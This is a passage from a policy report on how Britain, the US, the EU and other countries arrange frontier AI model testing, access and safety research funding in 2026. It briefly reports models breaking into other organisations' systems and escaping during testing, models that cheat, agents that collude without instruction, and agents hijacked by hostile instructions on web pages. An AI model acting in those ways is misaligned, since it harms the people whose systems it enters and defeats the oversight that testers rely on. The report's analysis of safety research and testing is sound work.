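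The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, but the administration's conduct that summer makes the word "voluntary" harder to accept. Ten days after the signing, Anthropic disclosed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use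 new models.

A company has good reason to let a government test its models after seeing that government suspend a competitor's. This probably makes American access more dependable than the agreements alone would, but it also makes a developer's consent weak evidence that it thinks the tests are worthwhile.

### The September 2026 interruption

The same pressure soon affected Britain. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the developers are American and that the government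 had treated "every new frontier model" this way. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier that month, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The new request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched all three on 22 September. AISI could therefore have tested them through the public interface, which it could not do with Mythos 5.1, but the safeguards would have been on and the results would have come too late to influence the release.

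On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, which is the time between the newspaper reports of the decision and its reversal. The real gap was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. Access does seem to have returned, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in November.

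The American position was understandable, since any government would want to check its own systems before a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra spread. But the White House could have let American agencies go first without keeping AISI out until they had finished. AISI is much better funded than CAISSI, so excluding it also delayed test results that American agencies could have used.

Both companies had cooperated with AISI for years, and they stopped because a third party asked them to. AISI could therefore have lost its access even if it had excellent relations with every laboratory.

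### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the European AI Office powers that neither AISI nor CAISI has. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can demand information under Article 91 and fine a company that fails to respond or gives misleading answers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

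According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. When the Office requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fine for refusing. It may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, covers nearly every level in the table of access: the interface, the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so that a company cannot technically comply while making the tests too slow to be practical. It can also require the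 company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which provides half of the two-way blindness that researchers recommend.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management and staff, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could limit the choice of experts, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

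These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover and an evaluation unit of 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may include some of the 36 people Stan counted. AISI has a larger technical staff but none of these powers.

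So far the AI Office has used the milder part of its authority. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training methods, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). It asked companies whose models pose systemic risk extra questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations.

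In October the Commission disclosed that it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken the next step of demanding access to a model. This restraint is partly deliberate, since the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions fall short.

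The incidents exposed a possible gap in the EU AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act mainly regulates models that companies offer on the European market, which suggests that it does not. But developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before release. If the Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested, the AI Office will have extensive access to released models and perhaps none to the unreleased ones that AISI and CAISI test by agreement.

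### Should access depend on goodwill?

| Basis | Access | Time allowed | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with AISI | Varies, and has included versions with safeguards off | No guaranteed period | No penalty |
| CAISSI's agreements | Models before release, often with reduced safeguards | None in the announced terms | No penalty in the announced terms |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | No penalty in the order, though the administration has restricted releases |
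| EU AI Act | Up to the access the developer's own employees have | The Commission sets a deadline in each request | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it makes testing faster and developers more candid. There is good evidence that it is faster. AISI can test a new model on its hardest range within days. The AI Office has to consult a board and state its legal grounds to demand access, and four months after gaining that power it had not publicly demanded access to any model. New models arrive every few weeks, so a model could easily be out of date before a legal request is completed.

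Candour is harder to measure. A developer may plausibly tell a tester where its model is weakest if it expects help, but have lawyers check every answer if it expects a fine. The dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI has found suggest that companies do give it useful access. But the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their own incidents were not enough. Companies may be much less open about an embarrassing accident than about a model they want help with, even though outsiders most need the facts after an accident.

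AISI lost its access in September, so the risk of relying on goodwill is no longer hypothetical. Even a 17-day gap can cover the whole period in which AISI could have warned a developer about a new model before its release, and a later test cannot undo the launch. Because access is voluntary, a developer can also avoid early testing altogether by keeping its weights private and declining to cooperate, although AISI can test open-weight models without permission.

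Governments can have a legal power to compel access and still rely on cooperation. The European Commission talks to companies first and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cyber security agency access to Mythos before those powers took effect. Companies have more reason to offer access when they know a regulator can compel it, and testers with a legal fallback have less to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. The more sensible design is probably voluntary access for routine testing, with a narrow power to compel it when a company refuses.

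Britain has promised something similar but has not delivered it. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In November 2026 AISI still had no power to compel access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that only legislation could change that. They suggested that AISI meanwhile rely less on early access and do more work that does not need it, such as supporting British assurance firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done.

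Any bill would need to apply clearly to models before their release, or it would repeat the uncertainty in the EU's AI Act. Parliament would also have to decide whether AISI should hold the new power. Companies may speak more freely to AISI because it cannot punish them, so it might be better to give the power to a regulator that could call on AISI's staff.

A British law would have only partly solved the problem in September. It would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal reason to refuse an informal White House request. But a formal American order, like the one that suspended Mythos 5 in June, would have left them with conflicting legal duties in the two countries. The companies are based in the United States and have far more to lose there, so they would probably have obeyed the American order and delayed or cancelled the British release. Britain therefore also needs an understanding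 with Washington, for example that AISI can start testing at the same time as the American agencies.

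## How does Britain divide the work between its safety institute and its research councils?

When AISI lost early access to new models in September 2026, only part of Britain's publicly funded work on AI safety was at risk. A mathematician who studies how training goes wrong and a sociologist who watches caseworkers use the housing tool can both continue their work without unreleased models. Other public bodies pay for most research of that kind, though AISI has also become a funder.

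### The work to be divided

Public assurance depends on at least seven kinds of work, which differ in how urgent they are, how much secrecy they need and who has the skills to do them.

| Work | Example | Main British body | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent testing of named models | Four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | NCSC |
| Development of test methods | Building a cyber range | AISI | Universities with public grants |
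| Basic research | Why training can give a model unintended aims | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) | AISI, Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Social research | How caseworkers respond to a tool's rankings | Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Responsible AI UK | AISI, Alan Turing Institute |
| Training of researchers | Doctoral places and fellowships | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Alan Turing Institute |
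| Computing resources | Supercomputers and cloud services for universities | UKRI | AISI, cloud companies |
| Measurement standards | An agreed way to state how uncertain a score is | National Physical Laboratory | AISI |

EPSRC, ESRC and Innovate UK, which funds businesses, are all parts of UKRI. UKRI also funds Responsible AI UK, a research programme led by the University of Southampton. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for AI and data science, and the National Physical Laboratory maintains the country's reference standards for quantities such as mass and time.

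Urgent testing suits a single employer with security-cleared staff and good relations with developers. Basic research suits many separate groups, because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. Some research on test methods should also be kept separate from the institute that runs the tests. Someone who suspects that Zero Energy is a poor model of a real company's network should be able to get a grant to investigate without asking AISI for the money. Britain divides measurement work in a similar way, with the National Physical Laboratory maintaining the standard for the kilogram and local trading standards officers checking the scales in shops.

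A complete separation would be wasteful, though. AISI's testers are often the first to see a new problem, such as models that cheat, and they know which answers would help them most.

UKRI is by far the largest funder in the table. In February 2026 it committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or about £400 million a year, six times AISI's £66 million. Most of this has little to do with safety. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities, and the announcement lists no separate budget for it. It does list figures for computing, including up to £250 million for cloud services for researchers and £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer in Cambridge.

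Training is also broad. The 20 Turing AI Fellows that UKRI announced in October 2026 work on subjects from personalised medicine to nuclear safety. Two new AI laboratories will also take doctoral students, according to *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* from SES, a consortium of universities in southern England. Some of these people may later work on evaluation, in which case AISI would benefit from training it doesn't pay for.

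### How the bodies choose what to work on

AISI's managers plan their work around a threat or a release date. If a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at hacking, the managers can take staff off other projects and have results within days. They can also respond to surprises, as AISI did when it built a new simulation soon after the July 2026 incident.

A research council chooses among the proposals it receives and relies on peer review, so a researcher can raise a danger that nobody in government has thought of. However, the council can't count on getting an answer to any particular question. If no strong team proposes a study of caseworkers and ranking tools, for example, nobody does one. In September 2026 UKRI announced changes to how it assesses grants, partly to speed up decisions and partly to deal with generative AI.

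The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious, high-risk research, gives much more discretion to individual programme directors. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains how he cancelled a competition shortly before applications closed. The winners would have developed specialised AI systems for his programme, Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple now expected that general-purpose frontier models would soon have many of the same abilities, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. A colleague suggested cancelling the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call.

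A council would find it hard to abandon a published competition like that, and the teams preparing bids presumably lost their work. But a slower process might have committed the money to research that was about to become redundant. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into software tools. Moving this quickly makes the programme depend heavily on one director's forecast.

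### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, aims to produce evidence through formal verification. In this method, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification in every situation the proof covers. AISI's tests can't provide this kind of evidence. If a model fails ten runs on a cyber range, the results show only that it failed those ten times. A proof about a firewall, by contrast, could cover every message that someone might send through it, including ones no tester would think to try.

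Such proofs have been too slow and expensive to write for most software. The programme is meant to get AI agents to write them in large numbers, using tools that it will release as open source. People need not trust the agents, because a proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check. An agent might search for months for a "certificate", a mathematical object whose existence guarantees that, say, a controller keeps a power grid stable. A small, well-understood program can then check it with far less effort.

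The weak point is the specification. In principle, someone could prove that the housing tool never changes its ranking when only the surname changes. The proof would not show that the ranking was fair, because the tool could still use postcodes to similar effect. Ammann accepts that trust in verified systems depends on specifications and assumptions that people have to check carefully. One strand of the programme therefore funds social research on how the people affected should help decide what level of risk is acceptable. It also covers how a regulator could accept a company's proof without simply trusting that it describes the product on sale.

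The programme has scaled back its ambitions for governing AI while raising those for its tools. In 2024 it planned to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against mathematical guarantees. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on that is less likely, and the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. That makes it a useful complement to AISI, whose cyber tests show how quickly attackers' tools are improving. But AISI is usually asked what a particular new model can do, and the programme does little to answer that because no one can yet write a specification for everything a general-purpose model should avoid.

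### The Systemic Safety Grants

AISI ran its first grant scheme jointly with UKRI. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the original 2024 notice, argues that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model. This argument resembles the case for socio-technical evaluation, but with more attention to whole sectors such as health, finance and the law.

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports an initial budget of £4 million for the scheme, rising to £8.5 million. Applicants could ask for up to £200,000 each, so the initial £4 million would cover 20 full grants. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) asked for research on weaknesses that might matter within two to five years and ways to reduce them.

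The councils ran the competition and AISI chose the winners. According to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, EPSRC and Innovate UK received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers reduced these to 82, and an expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the shortlist. AISI then selected 20 projects, or about one in 15 applications. The rules also allowed the organisers to choose part of the shortlist at random, which can be sensible when many proposals are of similar quality, because small differences in their scores mean little.

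Judging by their titles, about half of the projects study people, workplaces or public services more than the technology. Queen Mary University of London is studying how workers can help counter AI risks. The University of Nottingham is working out how organisations should investigate AI incidents and learn from them, which became more pressing after AISI's own incident in 2026. The Universities of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin are studying the safety of AI in the public sector, which is close to the housing example. Other teams work on wearable devices, driverless cars, investment advice and AI agents that might collude without being told to.

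Most of the money went to universities, but the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has an award for work on high-hazard sites, and the health technology company Newton's Tree has one for the use of language models in clinics. AISI probably reached these groups more easily through a call for proposals than it could have by recruiting. It said it hoped to fund groups it knew little about or had underestimated.

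For example, in autumn 2024 Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford applied to study AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Such an agent could read a hostile instruction on a web page and carry it out using the user's passwords. The project's title includes "Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification", which suggests the team wanted to define safe behaviour, test for it, and find ways to guarantee it.

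The first application needed only an approximate budget. Reviewers from outside AISI and UKRI assessed it, and the organisers were due to tell applicants by mid-December whether they were shortlisted. Shortlisted teams submitted detailed budgets by 9 January 2025 and went before the panel. AISI made the award in the first half of the year, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* announced it as one of the 20. The process took months, which is quick for a research grant.

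AISI expected the projects to produce their main findings over the next 12 months. Under the scheme's terms, the Oxford team had to present work in progress at regular meetings with the other grant holders. The team would own its results but had to make every reasonable effort to share them, and had to release any software under an open-source licence. These terms are good for assurance because other evaluators can reuse the tests.

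The project's results are much harder to trace than its inputs. AISI's list of awards gives each project's leaders, organisations and title, so to find out what the Oxford grant produced, an outsider has to search the team's later papers for an acknowledgement. By contrast, AISI often publishes its own test results within weeks. A public list of the papers, tools and failures from each grant would cost little, and without one it is difficult to judge whether the scheme was worth £4 million.

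AISI's own measure of success for this first phase was whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants in a second. AISI's 2025 page *Grants* describes applications as closed and the 20 projects as under way, but does not mention the second phase. If the larger grants never follow, the first phase will have produced pilot studies that nobody continues.

### The Alignment Project

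AISI's second large scheme, the Alignment Project, funds more technical research and has attracted much more money than the first. It supports alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK government launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million.

The backers include AISI, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, several philanthropic funds, and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, was to pass on up to $1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute for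 work in Canada. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, which can be as useful as cash to a university team running experiments on large models.

| Scheme | Opened | Size of grant | Who assessed the proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Outside reviewers and a panel, through EPSRC and Innovate UK; AISI made the final choice | 20 awards from over 300 applications |
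| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | AISI, whose researchers helped shortlisted applicants | — |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | AISI, outside experts and the other funders | 60 awards from over 800 applications |

The Alignment Project relied much more on AISI's own staff than the Systemic Safety Grants did. Applicants first sent an outline with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors considered whether the work was relevant, feasible, original and likely to be useful, and whether the team could deliver it. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later, which left very little time for each of the more than 800 outlines.

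AISI then assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an expert who would spend four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions, a sensible precaution because people tend to favour plans they have helped to write. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. That may have been necessary to bring so many funders together, but it gives companies some say in which safety research goes ahead.

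AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which 101 reached the shortlist. The average award works out at roughly £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant. The 60 projects cover subjects from economics to learning theory, and several show why this research needs a different home from urgent testing:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
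- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what happens when a designer can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets, which no employer can do with a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, in the hope of making the results of training easier to predict.
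- Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.

None of this would help AISI decide whether a model is safe to release next week. But if Van Roy's model works, evaluators could use it to work out which signs of misalignment to look for in every later system. The awards are less than a year old, so it is too early to expect major results.

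The scheme's future is less certain than its launch suggested. When AISI announced the awards, it said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. A later version of AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects other academic grants. A university can't easily plan a research group around a funder whose next round may not happen. Research councils do better in this respect because they have long budgets and regular calls.

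AISI had also lost some of its alignment researchers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported in June that they had joined others from Timaeus, an alignment research group, to found a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* argues that the AI companies' experimental research is unlikely to give enough confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. The group plans to pursue several theoretical approaches at once and automate much of the work. AISI's notice does not connect the delay to these departures, but losing alignment researchers must make it harder to support 60 projects.

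### Should AISI fund research?

In a November 2026 article, Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not go further in this direction, and they give becoming a research funder as an example of what it should avoid. They regard its technical staff as its most important asset and worry about spreading them too thinly. In their view, AISI should concentrate on work only it can do, and several other British bodies already know how to award grants.

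They make the point briefly, and AISI was already a funder when they wrote. Still, a rough calculation shows how much staff time could be involved. Suppose research sponsors spent half a day a week on each shortlisted team. For 101 teams over four weeks, that comes to about 200 days, or nearly a working year for one person. If supporting each of the 60 winners then took half a day a month, AISI would need another 360 days every year. An institute with over 100 technical staff could manage this, but the burden is much heavier if it falls on a few alignment specialists, who are the hardest for AISI to replace.

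AISI can use grants to get ideas and skills that it would struggle to hire. Few sociologists of work or clinical safety experts would join a government institute for a year to study one question, and AISI would not need most of them permanently. Grant holders also benefit from the link to AISI. It told applicants to its Challenge Fund that their research could feed into its tests of real models and its policy advice, which EPSRC could not offer on its own. The fund aimed to decide on applications within about ten weeks, so it could support work on questions that would be out of date by the end of an ordinary council competition.

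But funding can make outsiders less independent. Academics who hope for another AISI grant may hesitate to publish a paper calling its tests misleading, even if nobody at AISI would hold it against them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't raise this risk, but it seems a better reason for limiting AISI's role than the demands on its staff. The risk is small while UKRI remains a far larger funder of computer science, but it would grow if the councils began leaving AI safety to AISI.

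The Systemic Safety Grants are a reasonable compromise. AISI described the problem and made the final choice, while the councils found the reviewers and handled the process. A stricter version would have AISI suggest the questions and supply tools or data but leave the final choice to the panel, at least for research on the quality of AISI's own tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for research on verifying what AI systems and agents have done. They want AISI to help the Advanced Research and Invention Agency set research priorities and to lend it technical teams. That would keep AISI out of grant administration, but lending staff would still take them away from testing, so the proposal only partly meets Cavanaugh and Camilleri's own objection.

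### Overlap, and the risks that nobody has to test for

Several British bodies now pay for similar basic research. AISI, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) all back the Alignment Project, while ARIA also runs Safeguarded AI and EPSRC funds related mathematics and computer science. This duplication is mostly harmless, because nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will succeed, and a researcher with an unfashionable idea can try a second funder if the first rejects it.

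Competition for specialists is a bigger problem. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They will do different work from AISI, but they will want to hire people who understand frontier AI as well as biology or cyber security, the same people AISI has spent three years trying to attract. The Treasury also wants AISI's extra £120 million to pay for technical standards as well as testing and research. The National Physical Laboratory has far more experience of making measurements agree between laboratories, so AISI would do well to share the standards work with it.

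The Alan Turing Institute's work is also moving closer to AISI's. In 2026 a review for UKRI found scientific excellence at the Turing but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted it to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. By the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) had reported "positive progress" on value for money.

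Some people object to the Turing's new mission. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, one critic says the Turing should be a powerhouse for advice to government on subjects such as ethical regulation, and an employee calls a single focus "too narrow". The reviewers had good grounds for wanting a clearer purpose, but Britain already had a well-funded institute for AI security and has no equivalent for the ordinary social effects of AI.

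The government does support research on some social risks. AISI has studied political persuasion and emotional reliance in thousands of people, and the Turing won a Systemic Safety Grant to study how AI-generated disinformation could lead to public disorder during a security incident. The government has also promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. These subjects either relate to security or worry many voters.

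Discrimination is the clearest gap. AISI concentrates on security, so it is unlikely to check whether the housing tool treats families differently because of their surnames. ESRC or Responsible AI UK could fund a study, but only if a good team applied, and the funding would end with the project. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, another part of UKRI, has placed researchers in government departments and the communications regulator Ofcom to advise on AI regulation and public trust. These researchers can improve policy, but their role does not include running tests.

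The 20 systemic grants, only about half of which are mainly about people and institutions, also received less money, at most £4 million compared with £27 million for alignment. Some of the difference is reasonable, because alignment research needs expensive computing and much of its money came from companies and charities. Social research is cheaper, but someone still needs to keep a method up to date after the first paper.

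A housing agency might therefore find an excellent British study of how caseworkers follow AI rankings, but no public body responsible for turning it into a test the agency could run. ESRC could fund the fieldwork, the National Physical Laboratory could help define the measurements, and AISI could add the finished test to Inspect. But ministers would first have to make one of them responsible for the test.

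## How do other countries divide the work, and what do they test together?

The United States comes closer than Britain to having a public body that turns research into tests other people can run. This is because NIST has long built measurements for others to use, and it now has separate teams for AI testing and AI measurement. Other governments have placed their institutes in a ministry, a university or a group of existing laboratories. Where an institute is placed affects how quickly it can test a new model, which experts it can call on, and how well its work would survive a change of minister.

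| Place | Main home of testing | Longer-term research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI, with security agencies | The rest of NIST (measurement) and the National Science Foundation (grants) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry ministry | CIFAR and the National Research Council |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of existing public bodies | The partners themselves, including the computer science institute Inria |
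| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | The same centre |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | The same institute |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Other public institutes, such as the National Institute of Informatics |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | CSIRO, the national science agency |
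| European Union | European AI Office | Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme |

### Testing, measurement and grants in the United States

In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described how it divides the work. CAISI evaluates leading American and foreign models. It runs automated tests of general skills such as software engineering, makes rapid assessments of new Chinese models, and leads the government's testing of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory works on the science of measurement, including the ARIA programme and tests of tools that detect deepfakes.

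CAISI would struggle to hire weapons and malware specialists on $10 million a year, so it relies on those at other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce has members from the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. As a result, much of the work happens in agencies that publish very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November 2026 the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents about the voluntary testing framework, although the government had reached an agreement with the group that sued for them. The executive order of June 2026 also gave new tasks to Homeland Security and the Treasury, including a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive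 Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Roles inside NIST overlap, because CAISI also develops methods. It built an imitation of Google's office software to study how attackers hijack AI agents, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also wrote draft guidelines on automated evaluation, which later became a starting point for international guidance.

In July 2026 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Models may have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training, so AITE keeps its data private. It accepts two kinds of participant (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task and learn how the top models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and scoring. NIST plans a public leaderboard that lists each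 model by name, with its score and the uncertainty of that score.

In principle, a housing agency could submit old applications to AITE, along with experienced caseworkers' rankings of them, and find out which models come closest to those rankings. That would be much more informative to a buyer than a score on a cyber range. But AITE started with results from a single model on only three tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, with enough security for sensitive government data, but has set no dates. Developers also choose whether to enter, so one that expects a poor score can stay away. Because AITE tests only models, it could not show whether a tired caseworker would notice a bad ranking.

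The National Science Foundation, which is independent of NIST, funds university research. In 2023, for example, its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme began funding work on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn from data. An academic who thinks CAISI's tests are poor can therefore seek money from a body with no stake in them. This separation is less clear in Britain, where AISI awards grants itself. The American arrangement makes it slower to turn a finding into a working test, because the researcher has to interest a second agency in it. CAISI can get tests faster through research agreements, which give it access to partners' private benchmarks. In March its partners included METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University, as well as more than 290 organisations in a consortium.

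Continuity is the weakest part of the American design. The Information Technology Laboratory has run public evaluations of new technologies for decades, but CAISI has had three names in three years and exists because of administrative decisions. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, includes a section on the centre. Passing a similar bill could give the centre a firmer footing.

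### Smaller institutes and their hosts

Canada's five-year pledge averages C$10 million a year, so its institute relies on others for much of its research. CIFAR funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council works on the government's own priorities. The institute can get both unexpected ideas and answers to particular questions without building a large laboratory. But it may be slow to test a new model, because the researchers it relies on have other work and other employers.

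France set up INESIA in 2025 without creating a new legal entity. It links the state's cyber security agency, Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. These bodies already had staff and equipment, and they would survive if a later government dropped INESIA. However, each has its own management, and an urgent test has to compete with their other work. INESIA's advice to other evaluators suits a body in that position. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which is to find out what decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

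In Singapore and South Korea, testers work alongside researchers, so a new method can reach a live test without a grant competition. Singapore has used this well despite its size, and its institute ran the models and built the analysis tools for two of the joint exercises described below. Housing testers with researchers is probably the most promising arrangement for a government that cannot match AISI's budget, though the host organisation's interests can conflict with the institute's. South Korea's host develops AI itself, so the institute needs some independence from it. The institute is at least fairly secure, because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it.

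Japan's institute serves several ministries, which probably does more to help them agree on methods than to speed up the work. It also draws on other public bodies. For one joint test, it supplied translations of a safety dataset from the National Institute of Informatics.

Australia took part in joint tests before it had an institute. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the country drew on researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Since the expertise already existed, the main thing a new institute can add is a permanent team whose job is to be ready for the next test.

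The EU's AI Office needs evidence to enforce the law, so it has a firmer reason to keep testing than any voluntary institute. Horizon Europe pays for research in seven-year programmes, and the current one ends in 2027. This funding is steady enough to train researchers but far too slow for an enforcement case. When the Office needs an answer quickly, it has to use its own staff, appoint outside experts, or learn from other countries' institutes.

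### A network for measurement

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All ten were still members in July 2026. China and India, two of the largest users of AI, are not members.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as the network's coordinator. NIST, which hosted the meeting through CAISI, took a more openly national line in February 2026, when it promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network. Governments can agree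 on measurement more easily than on safety, because they can want accurate tests whatever they think of the risks. A focus on measurement may also be the only version of the network that Washington would still support.

The network has published three joint testing exercises, all from before the change of name.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14, in the knowledge test only | United States, Britain, Singapore |
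| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests of five kinds | 10 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
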